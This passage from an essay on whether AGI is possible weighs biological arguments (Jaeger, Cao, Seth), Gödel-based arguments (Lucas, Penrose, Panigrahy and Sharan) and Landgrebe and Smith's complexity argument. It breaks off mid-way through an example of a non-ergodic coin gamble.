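Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms cannot want anything, and that nothing is relevant to a system without wants. In a living cell, enzymes, membranes and the other parts produce and maintain one another. Theorists call this "organisational closure" and call a system that makes itself this way "autopoietic". A cell that stops working dies, so things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it, but nothing is good or bad for a program in this way.

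Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops the idea into three differences between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms make themselves and so have their own goals, while people give algorithms theirs. Second, a cell's "software" and "hardware" are inseparable, because the machinery that reads the genes is made from instructions in the genes, whereas computer engineers keep the two as separate as they can. Third, organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem has a precise form. Jaeger proposes renaming the field of AI "algorithmic mimicry". He says in one place that AGI is not possible in the current framework and in others that it is extremely unlikely, and he predicts that any AGI will come out of a biological laboratory. The subtitle of *Naturalizing relevance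 realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) goes further and calls agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational".

These differences are mostly real, but it isn't clear that they limit what a machine can do. The robot in the coconut example already has a goal but lacks a way to reach it. People often pursue goals that others set. An engineer who designs a bridge because the county ordered one needs no less intelligence than one who designs it for pleasure. Roli and colleagues, like Jaeger, take their definition of general intelligence from a list that includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". If that means choosing one's ultimate purposes without outside influence, the definition rules out much of what people build and call AI, and it may also rule out people, whose basic drives come from evolution.

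Jaeger argues that relevance in particular cannot be computed. To search for a solution, an algorithm needs a well-defined set of possibilities. To define that set, it must know which features of the situation are relevant. But finding the relevant features is itself a search, which needs its own well-defined set, and so on without end. Jaeger says that even a bacterium avoids this problem, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. So an inherited mechanism is enough to stop the regress. The bacterium didn't choose its mechanism, and Jaeger doesn't explain why a mechanism installed by engineers or produced by training couldn't also stop the regress.

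He concedes that he sees no reason to think algorithms cannot emulate autopoietic (self-producing) processes, and notes that researchers have known for decades how to generate them in simple simulated worlds. He doubts that the result would be alive or would capture everything an organism might do. Roli and colleagues consider the related objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. That may be true, but if an algorithm could behave the same way, organisms have no advantage at any task.

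More recent work in the same tradition distinguishes organisms from machines less sharply. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also ground agency in the way organisms produce themselves, but they want researchers to be able to test for it in artificial systems as well as in cells. They separate four conditions that others conflate: autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. A system can have some of these without the others. They agree that an organism's purposes come from within and that a hammer's come from its user, but they consider this one sign among several, not enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

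### From one known case to a requirement

The argument draws on the observation that every system known so far to have general intelligence has been alive. This is some evidence that life matters to intelligence, but the cases are not independent. Humans, chimpanzees and crows inherited cells, metabolism and DNA from common ancestors, and would share these features whether or not intelligence depends on them. A sample in which every member is alive can't show whether life is necessary for intelligence.

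Before the first aeroplanes, an observer could have said much the same about powered flight. Every creature that flew under its own power was alive, had grown from an egg or an embryo, and flapped its wings. Physicists can now say which of these facts mattered. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ *ρ* *v*<sup>2</sup> *S* *C*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A gull that weighs one kilogram and glides at ten metres per second on 0.2 square metres of wing stays up if *C* is about 0.8. A light aircraft that weighs a tonne and flies at fifty metres per second on sixteen square metres of wing needs a *C* of about 0.4. Metal wings and feathered ones can both reach these values. Nothing in the equation refers to feathers or metabolism, and flapping is just one way of getting air to move over a wing.

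The comparison between birds and aircraft shows that organisms doing something one way doesn't imply that it can only be done that way. It doesn't show that AGI is possible, because no one has an equation for intelligence from which we could work out which features of brains can be left out. Aircraft also don't repair themselves, feed on insects or raise young, as birds do. If "flight" had meant the whole life of a bird, sceptics of mechanical flight would have been right, so it matters that AGI is defined by a range of intellectual tasks and not by the whole life of a human being.

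The material does matter for some functions. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives digestion as an example of a function that requires a particular material property. Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that speeds up the reaction in which water splits starch into sugars. A computer simulation of this reaction produces no sugar.

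Even so, digestion in this sense doesn't require a living body. Manufacturers make glucose syrup from maize starch in steel tanks, with acid or purified enzymes. Because the chemistry is known, one can be confident that breaking down starch requires only something that breaks particular chemical bonds.

A sound argument that intelligence requires a particular substrate must name a property of that substrate, describe how some intellectual capability depends on it, and explain why nothing else could support that capability. Roli and colleagues name a property, organisational closure, and sketch a mechanism in which closure gives rise to goals and goals make things relevant. But they don't rule out that goals from another source, such as training, could also make things relevant. Closure also doesn't explain differences in intelligence well. A bacterium has it as fully as a crow does, and the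 crow's advantage in using tools lies in its brain.

### How far multiple realisability extends

If mental functions could occur in many different materials, the claim that intelligence needs living tissue would be hard to defend. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his claim was a premise in the most influential argument against identity theories, which hold that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Pain is the usual example. If an octopus can be in pain, and its nervous system is very unlike a human's, pain can't be identical to any state of the human brain. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological properties.

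The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* names several philosophers who question whether multiple realisability is as widespread as people had assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that we describe pain more loosely than we describe brains. If we described both at the same level of detail, human and octopus brains might turn out to be alike, or human and octopus pain might turn out to differ. Either way, the octopus would no longer be an example of the same state in a different material. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) think the burden of proof is on those who believe in multiple realisability, and doubt that researchers have good reason to expect many more cases.

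This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that silicon can do whatever neurons do. But it doesn't show that silicon can't, because a lack of confirmed cases may only mean that nobody has built or found one yet.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives a more direct reason to think that material matters. Neurons do much more than fire or not fire, though philosophers often treat them as switches, which many things could replace. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue and affects cells without passing through a synapse. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Replacing one signalling molecule with a similar one has partly different effects, because the substitute acts on other receptors. A replacement neuron that preserved all these effects, at the right speed, might have to be made of much the same material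 as the original. Simulating the chemistry instead could be impossible in practice, since simulating even a fraction of a millisecond of contact between two proteins takes a huge amount of computation.

Cao's argument comes much closer than "brains are alive" to a sound case that the substrate is necessary. Cao names particular properties, explains how they affect what neurons do, and gives a reason to think few substitutes exist. If the argument is right, it weakens thought experiments in which engineers replace neurons with chips one by one, because there may be no chip that does a neuron's job.

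Cao's argument concerns the brain's processes, whereas AGI is defined by results. Cao discusses the view that problem-solving must be multiply realisable because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it, and objects that this confuses the output of a process with the process itself. That is correct, and for the same reason, showing that the brain's way of reaching an answer needs brain tissue doesn't show that every way does. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and cites neural networks that recognise objects or process sounds as relatively successful examples. Cao's doubts are about reproducing the full range of mental life "in the wild".

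It is an open question whether only brains could perform the full range of tasks AGI requires, since each added task rules out some ways of building the machine. Cao's examples suggest a test, because they show that a task's demands strongly constrain how a network is organised. So far silicon has met those constraints for the narrow capacities Cao mentions. An argument against AGI would have to identify a combination of intellectual tasks for which silicon can't meet them.

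### Seth's biological naturalism

Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He has made it one of the best-known cases against conscious AI. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* won the English-language award in the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, and Nathan Gardels wrote about it in Noema magazine under the title *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026). Seth is more cautious than that title. He argues that a conscious artefact might have to be closer to a biological system than conventional digital computers are, but he doesn't claim to show that nobody can build one, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

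Critics doubt that even consciousness is limited to living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers biological naturalism indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

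Seth doesn't extend his view to intelligence, which he defines as what a system can do. He adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and describes AGI as hypothetical but not as impossible. He thinks consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he also finds it plausible that the two are independent, both logically and under the laws of nature. If they are, a machine that feels nothing could still be generally intelligent.

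## Lucas, Penrose and the arguments from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem proves that no machine can do everything a mind can, whatever the machine is made of. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument in two popular books. These arguments rely on a mathematical theorem, whereas arguments from living bodies depend on claims about tissue and evolution that new findings could overturn.

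### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

By the first incompleteness theorem, a system is incomplete if it is consistent, contains a certain amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The arithmetic must include both addition and multiplication, because a theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete.

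Gödel's proof shows how to construct a statement that *F* cannot settle. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Claims about what *F* can prove then become claims about numbers, which *F* can express. Let Prov(*n*) be the formula for "some number codes a proof in *F* of the formula with code number *n*". Gödel constructed a sentence *G* for which *F* proves

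*G* ↔ ¬Prov(⌜*G*⌝),

where ⌜*G*⌝ is the code number of *G*. Informally, *G* is true exactly when *F* does not prove it.

Suppose *F* proved *G*. Some number would then code the proof, and *F* could verify this by calculation, so *F* would also prove that *G* is provable. But *F* proves that *G* is equivalent to its own unprovability, so *F* would prove the negation of *G* and be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability. Showing that *F* can't disprove *G* requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a more complicated sentence in place of *G*.

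The theorem shows only that *F* does not prove *G*, although people often take it to show that some truths are beyond proof altogether. Another system can prove *G*, if only by adopting it as an axiom, but that system will have an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

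Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Any consistent formal system that contains simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove.
2. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
3. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic, because minds are.
4. Such a machine therefore cannot produce its Gödel sentence as true.
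5. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
6. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas defended the second premise by pointing out that a machine can have only a finite number of parts, types of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone with enough time and paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Every run of the machine would then correspond to a proof. Lucas allowed the machine to make random choices, but only between steps that do not lead to inconsistency.

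Turing had already considered this kind of argument. He objected that a person who answers a question that one machine cannot has beaten only that machine, since another machine might answer it. Lucas replied that the mechanist must first name a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds that machine's Gödel sentence. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas finds the Gödel sentence of the improved one. This is a good reply, and it involves no quantifier shift, because a different failure for each machine is enough for his conclusion.

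Lucas's conclusion is weaker than "AGI is impossible". He accepted that machines might outperform people at almost everything else, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling, even trivial". A machine that matched people at physics, law and languages but could not affirm its own Gödel sentence would not be a complete model of the mind, but it would be an AGI by most definitions.

Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might get the Gödel question right. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". So he ruled out only those artificial minds that work by fixed mechanical rules. If his argument works, that still excludes every program on an ordinary computer.

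### Obeying a program and asserting theorems

The second premise shifts from one formal system to another. Each step of a computer follows from its program, inputs and previous state, so one can write a formal system whose theorems describe those steps, such as "after step 5,000, memory cell 12 contains a 1". But Lucas needs a different system, whose theorems are the arithmetical statements the computer asserts. A fixed program doesn't guarantee that those statements are consistent.

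Gödel's theorem is about consistent formal systems, but Lucas applies it to computers in general, many of which make assertions that don't form a consistent theory. For example, a program might guess that 7 × 8 is 54, print this, check the guess by adding eight sevens, and print 56 as a correction. The two answers can't both be true, even though the processor followed every instruction correctly.

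Lucas said that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not policies, and compared them to "the occasional malfunctioning of a machine". He thought a machine that made and corrected such mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. But in 1950 Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part breaks or a circuit misfires, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but gives a false answer. Lucas's comparison fits errors of functioning, which leave the underlying program consistent. The program that printed 54 made an error of conclusion, which removing every hardware fault would not prevent.

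Turing (1947) had already given this reply to the argument from Gödel's theorem and related results in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. Those results show that a machine built to sort provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He argued that its designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and that human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not expected to be infallible.

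In a report the following year, Turing illustrated the point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. As a child, Gauss supposedly had to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on to 54. He wrote down 483 at once, because he had noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps. Turing imagined giving him a similar sum in which one number is 112 instead of the 111 that would fit the pattern. Gauss might use the same shortcut, miss the change and get the sum wrong, while slower children who added the numbers one by one would get it right.

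Lucas also considered a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that adopts unproved statements as extra axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He argued that this machine still follows definite rules, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for it too.

This overlooks one of the theorem's conditions. Suppose the machine goes through the statements of arithmetic in order, provisionally accepting each one. If it finds that a statement contradicts the axioms or its earlier choices, it switches to the negation and reconsiders the later statements. If the axioms are consistent, the machine changes its answer to any given statement only a finite number of times, and the answers it eventually settles on form a consistent and complete set. Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system of arithmetic can have such a set.

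This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the final answers are not the theorems of a formal system. A program could list every statement the machine ever accepts, including contradictory ones, but no program could list only the statements it accepts and never drops, since a contradiction might always turn up later. The machine's final answers are complete, but it generally can't determine which answers are final, and some of the final answers may be false.

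Lucas noticed the last problem. Rogers's machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence, and Lucas thought a machine liable to do that "would be no model for the human mind". But this assumes that human mathematicians would never permanently accept a falsehood, and Gödel's theorem does not support that assumption.

### Seeing that the sentence is true

The fifth premise, that a human can see the truth of the machine's Gödel sentence, requires the human to know that the machine's system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has become the standard response, and there is wide agreement that the arguments from Gödel's theorem against mechanism fail.

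Gödel's reasoning shows that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can usually prove this conditional too. To outdo *F* by showing that *G* is true, a person must also know that *F* is consistent, and people often cannot tell whether a system is consistent.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, can be added to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation proves this, so the new system contradicts itself. If it is true, the system only adds a truth to ordinary arithmetic, so it is consistent. Anyone who could simply see whether the system is consistent could therefore settle the conjecture, which nobody had done when Lucas wrote.

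Experts have also been wrong about their own systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that this system was inconsistent.

Lucas defended this step by arguing that people can fairly claim to be consistent because they don't assert everything, they withdraw contradictions when they find them, and they couldn't think without assuming their own consistency. On his argument, if people are consistent, a machine that models a human mind must be too, so the mechanist supplies the missing premise by proposing the model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas as writing in 1990 that he was offering "a schema for constructing a disproof".

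People's reasons for believing themselves consistent fall short of proof, and a machine could have the same reasons. It could review its past assertions, find few contradictions, note that it had corrected them, and conclude that its present beliefs are probably consistent. It could then conclude that the corresponding Gödel sentence is probably true. The second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency, but it doesn't prevent a machine from having evidence that it is consistent. Lucas therefore can't require proof from the machine unless he also requires it from people.

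In a discussion with Turing and others, recorded in the notes *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the mathematician Max Newman observed that a definite rule produces Gödel sentences, so a machine can produce them too. Lucas replied to this kind of objection that adding the rule to a machine makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. That is true, but to stay ahead of the machine, the human must then judge whether the new system is consistent, which may get harder as the systems become more complicated.

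One reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Asserting it would make Lucas inconsistent, so he can't consistently assert it, and the sentence is therefore true. Other people can see that it is true and consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacked.

Lucas could object that the English sentence is a trick, like the paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars. In his later *Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, he argued that Gödel's theorem resembles that paradox but avoids its vicious self-reference. He is right that Gödel's sentence is a legitimate statement of arithmetic. Even so, the English sentence shows that someone may be unable to answer a question about what they can assert, while everybody else can answer it easily, without any difference in intelligence.

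### Penrose's version

Penrose restated the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) in terms of computations that never stop. Suppose *A* is a procedure that examines a description of a computation and stops only when it determines that the computation will run for ever. Suppose also that *A* contains every method mathematicians have for determining this and is sound, meaning that it is never wrong when it stops.

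One can then construct a computation *K* that does what *A* does when *A* is run on *K*. If *A* stopped, its result would be that *K* runs for ever, but *K* would stop too, so the result would be false. So if *A* is sound, neither stops. A mathematician who knows that *A* is sound therefore knows that *K* runs for ever, although *A* can never establish it. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find mathematical truth.

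The word "knowably" leaves two possibilities open. Mathematicians might be using an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, or a sound one that they can't know to be sound. Penrose spent much of the book arguing against both. He accepted that individual mathematicians make errors but regarded these as correctable, and he based his case on what mathematicians can in principle establish beyond doubt. This avoids some of the difficulty about human errors, but it compares an idealised community of mathematicians with a computer that is not also assumed to have corrected all its errors.

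The logician Solomon Feferman replied in 1995 that Penrose's book contained several technical errors about logic. He also argued that mathematicians work by trial and error, insight and inspiration, rather than by searching mechanically through proofs. This undermines Penrose's comparison of mathematicians with computers, because a computer need not search mechanically through the consequences of fixed axioms either. Penrose accepted some of the technical corrections but maintained that his central argument survived them.

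Penrose answered the objection about knowability with a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to know which algorithm they use. Suppose I am the system *F*. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that *F* is sound, and that *F* remains sound with "I am *F*" added as an axiom. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system was supposed to prove everything I can see to be true on the assumption that I am *F*, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not *F*.

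David Chalmers argued that the contradiction in Penrose's second argument comes from the assumption that I know my own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine. If so, the argument gives a reason to doubt that people can know their own reasoning to be sound, but it doesn't support the claim that they aren't machines.

Penrose proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. He did not think this ruled out building an intelligent device, provided that the device used those processes too. Like Lucas, he argued that computation alone cannot produce a mind.

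### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

Gödel himself believed that the human mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded from them that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions to equations such as *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> = *z*<sup>2</sup>.

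Suppose some machine can prove exactly what human mathematicians could prove, and that all of it is true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then a truth that no human can prove. Logicians can translate that sentence into the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, so there is at least one such problem that people can never solve. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that a machine can match human mathematicians.

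According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel denied that unsolvable problems exist because he thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. Someone who finds that unconvincing can accept Gödel's disjunction and still believe that the mind is a machine. In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly argued that, for all anyone knows, he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

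### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a theorem that makes the assumption about consistency explicit. The theorem states that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning, as the paper defines these terms. The system receives instances of a task and either solves each one or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".

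- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on testing or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving it too.

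The third definition is demanding, because a single instance that a human can solve and the system never solves is enough to disqualify it.

The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops on every input. In the simplest case, the system *A* always answers eventually and gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, that runs *A* on the program's own code. It then loops forever if *A* answers "well-behaved" and stops at once if *A* gives any other answer.

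If *A* answered "well-behaved", the program would loop for ever and the answer would be false. An accurate *A* therefore never gives that answer, so the program always stops and is well-behaved. People who trust *A* to be accurate can follow this reasoning to the correct answer, which *A* can't give. So *A* fails on an instance that they can solve with a short proof, and it doesn't have human-level reasoning.

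A more general version of the proof covers systems that make random choices or don't always finish. Here the program receives a step-by-step record of a run of *A* and first checks that the record is genuine, so it never has to wait for *A* to finish. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

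They also give a version with a time limit. For a task with about *T* possible states, an accurate and trusted system that runs for slightly fewer than *T* steps must sometimes answer "don't know" when asked whether one state can be reached from another, even though people who trust the system have a short proof that it can't be reached.

Training a new system to solve Gödel_program doesn't remove the limit. The new system can give the right answer about the old program, but Panigrahy and Sharan can construct another program that runs the new system instead.

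Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system. They note that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem would rule out AGI only if an AGI had to be accurate and trusted in their sense and also had to match humans on every instance. The usual definition of AGI requires neither, and people don't meet that standard themselves.

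A hypothetical engineer, Anna, never makes a false claim. In front of her is a button wired to a motor. If she presses the button to say that the motor will stop, it runs for ever. If she doesn't press it within an hour, the motor stops. Anna can't press the button without making a false claim, but a bystander who trusts her can correctly predict that the motor will stop. By the theorem's logic, Anna doesn't have human-level reasoning. The theorem covers only systems that can be written as a program, so it doesn't formally apply to her. But she can't give the right answer for the same reason that *A* can't give it for Gödel_program, which is that giving the answer would make it false.

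The bystander's proof also assumes that Anna is accurate. If she has made false claims before, she may press the button, in which case the bystander will be wrong. Likewise, the humans' proof that Gödel_program stops is only as reliable as their trust in *A*, which may rest on a finite number of tests.

The theorem does not rule out human-level reasoning in a system that sometimes makes false claims, a possibility Turing suggested in 1947. Panigrahy and Sharan partly rule this out with a second result about calibrated systems. They call a system calibrated if, for every program, the probability it gives for "halts" or "does not halt" is within 0.25 of the true probability. For any calibrated system that always finishes, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

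The theorem's definition of calibration is much stricter than the usual one. A weather forecaster is usually called well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance, even if she is badly wrong about some of them. The theorem's definition has to hold for every program separately, so a calibrated system can never be confidently wrong about any program. Neither result applies to a system that is right on average but occasionally confident about something false.

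The other option is to give up trust. The theorem allows an accurate system with human-level reasoning as long as nobody assumes that it is accurate. That assumption is stronger than ordinary trust. Patients trust a good doctor without believing that she has never made a wrong diagnosis. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system might have all three properties under more relaxed definitions and still be useful in many practical applications.

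## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the mind cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, but their argument does not depend on Gödel's theorem. They accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, but deny that anyone can write down mathematics that predicts how a brain will behave, and conclude that no computer can do what a brain does. They made this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), kept its core in the second edition (2025), and defended it against newer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

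### From algorithms to AGI

The 2026 paper contains a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Computers execute algorithms.
2. Algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
5. Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

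On this view, faster hardware would make no difference, because the computer would still have no model of the mind to run.

The book contains two further premises that the short version leaves out. The first is that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. The second is that such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.

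Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as a machine that either equals or exceeds human intelligence, or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. The second alternative concerns results, so their conclusion conflicts with the claim that AGI in the capability sense is possible. They also mean "impossible" in a strong sense, comparing AGI to a perpetual motion machine and saying that the obstacle lies in "a priori reasons of mathematics", as it does for the halting problem (determining for every program whether it eventually stops).

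### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A pendulum clock is a logic system. An airliner has millions of parts, which makes it complicated but not complex in their sense. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed their book, lists the seven marks of a complex system that the book describes.

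- It evolves. Elements come and go, its boundaries shift, and new types of element can appear.
- Its elements interact in ways that depend on what they are. Mass and velocity are enough to work out every interaction in a Newtonian system, but the proteins in a cell have different roles, and these can change.
- All four of the basic forces of physics typically act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over its possible states don't predict the path it will take.
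- It is driven. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on context, because the line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later.

The 2026 paper has a similar list of six, without chaos, and treats non-ergodicity as the formal core of the argument.

The weather and the stock market fit this description well. Simon is less sure about the brain, since neuroscientists debate how much chaos a healthy one contains. He also argues that computers can have many of the same properties. For example, training a neural network means adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Different runs settle around different parameter values and stay there, so the process is non-ergodic, and a small change in the starting point can alter where a run settles.

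Landgrebe and Smith have answered examples of this kind by saying that a program may imitate some of a complex system's output without being a complex system itself. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't affect whether AGI in the capability sense is possible.

### Two senses of "model"

The second and third premises of the short argument use "model" differently. The second premise, that algorithms implement mathematical models, covers today's AI only if trained models count as mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith count them, describing an artificial neural network as an "implicit mathematical model" that an optimisation algorithm generates from training data. In the third premise, a model is a description of another system that is accurate enough to predict it.

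When the two senses are written out, the premises are that every program computes some mathematical function and that no program describes a brain accurately enough to predict it. Both premises could be true even if a machine could do everything people can do. The argument rules out such a machine only if we add the book's further premise that human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain.

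The Go program AlphaGo shows why that premise needs support. Landgrebe and Smith call it "a stunning achievement" and say that, by playing against itself, it generated strategies absent from the examples its engineers supplied. It maps board positions to moves without describing any Go player's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith stress that this method works only in narrow settings with fixed rules. If so, some fact about the tasks must explain why handling a broader range of them requires emulating a brain when playing Go does not.

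The 2026 paper offers one piece of evidence that intelligence requires the whole system. Intoxication and neurological disease impair thought even when they disturb only part of the brain. This shows that a human brain needs most of its parts in working order, but a different kind of system might be intelligent without those parts.

The premise that an emulation requires a predictive model is also doubtful as a general rule about making intelligent things. Evolution produced brains without any equations for them, because animals whose behaviour worked left more offspring. Intelligence can therefore arise without a predictive model of it. Machine learning is similar in that engineers choose a measure of success and a procedure for improving on it, but need not know beforehand how the finished network will solve a problem. This similarity doesn't show that training can produce general intelligence.

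Landgrebe and Smith reject the idea of evolving intelligent machines, partly because nobody can model how evolution works. But this objection works only if people must be able to model a process before they can use it, and people often use processes they can't model. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) remarks that people constantly build things they don't understand, and suggests that the book's real lesson may be that nobody could give formal guarantees about how an intelligent machine will behave.

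Simon finds a similar ambiguity in "emulation". Emulating a particular hurricane means predicting where and when it will reach land, while emulating hurricanes in general means producing simulated storms that form, turn and die out as real ones do. Meteorologists can do the second far better than the first. Someone who hopes to live on as a computer copy may need an emulation of their particular brain, but an AGI would at most need to be a new member of the type "system with human-level intelligence", which may be much broader than "system as complex as a human". Simon adds that nobody has yet shown that even building such a system is possible.

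### Ergodicity and the losing bet

One person who rolls a fair die six thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do six thousand people who roll it once each. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity when these two averages agree in the long run. In symbols, if *X*(*t*) is the quantity at time *t* and *E*[*X*] its average over all the ways the process could go, then

lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*].

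The process is non-ergodic with respect to that quantity if the average over time doesn't exist, or if it has a nonzero probability of differing from *E*[*X*]. For example, suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone takes one at random and tosses it for ever. The chance of heads averaged over both coins is 50%, but the proportion of heads in their tosses will settle at 90% or 10%, depending on which coin they took.

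Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters on economics. A player stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a player gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

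After a hundred rounds, a player who started with £100 and got fifty heads has about 52 pence. The average over all possible players is about £13,000, but only about 14% of them finish with more than £100. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, a 2024 paper that uses the same gamble, explains that a few players with exponentially growing wealth dominate the average while nearly everyone else has almost nothing.

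A short rule turns this into a winning game. If the player stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth each round and keeps the rest, the typical growth factor is

*g*(*f*) = √((1 + 0.5*f*)(1 − 0.4*f*)).

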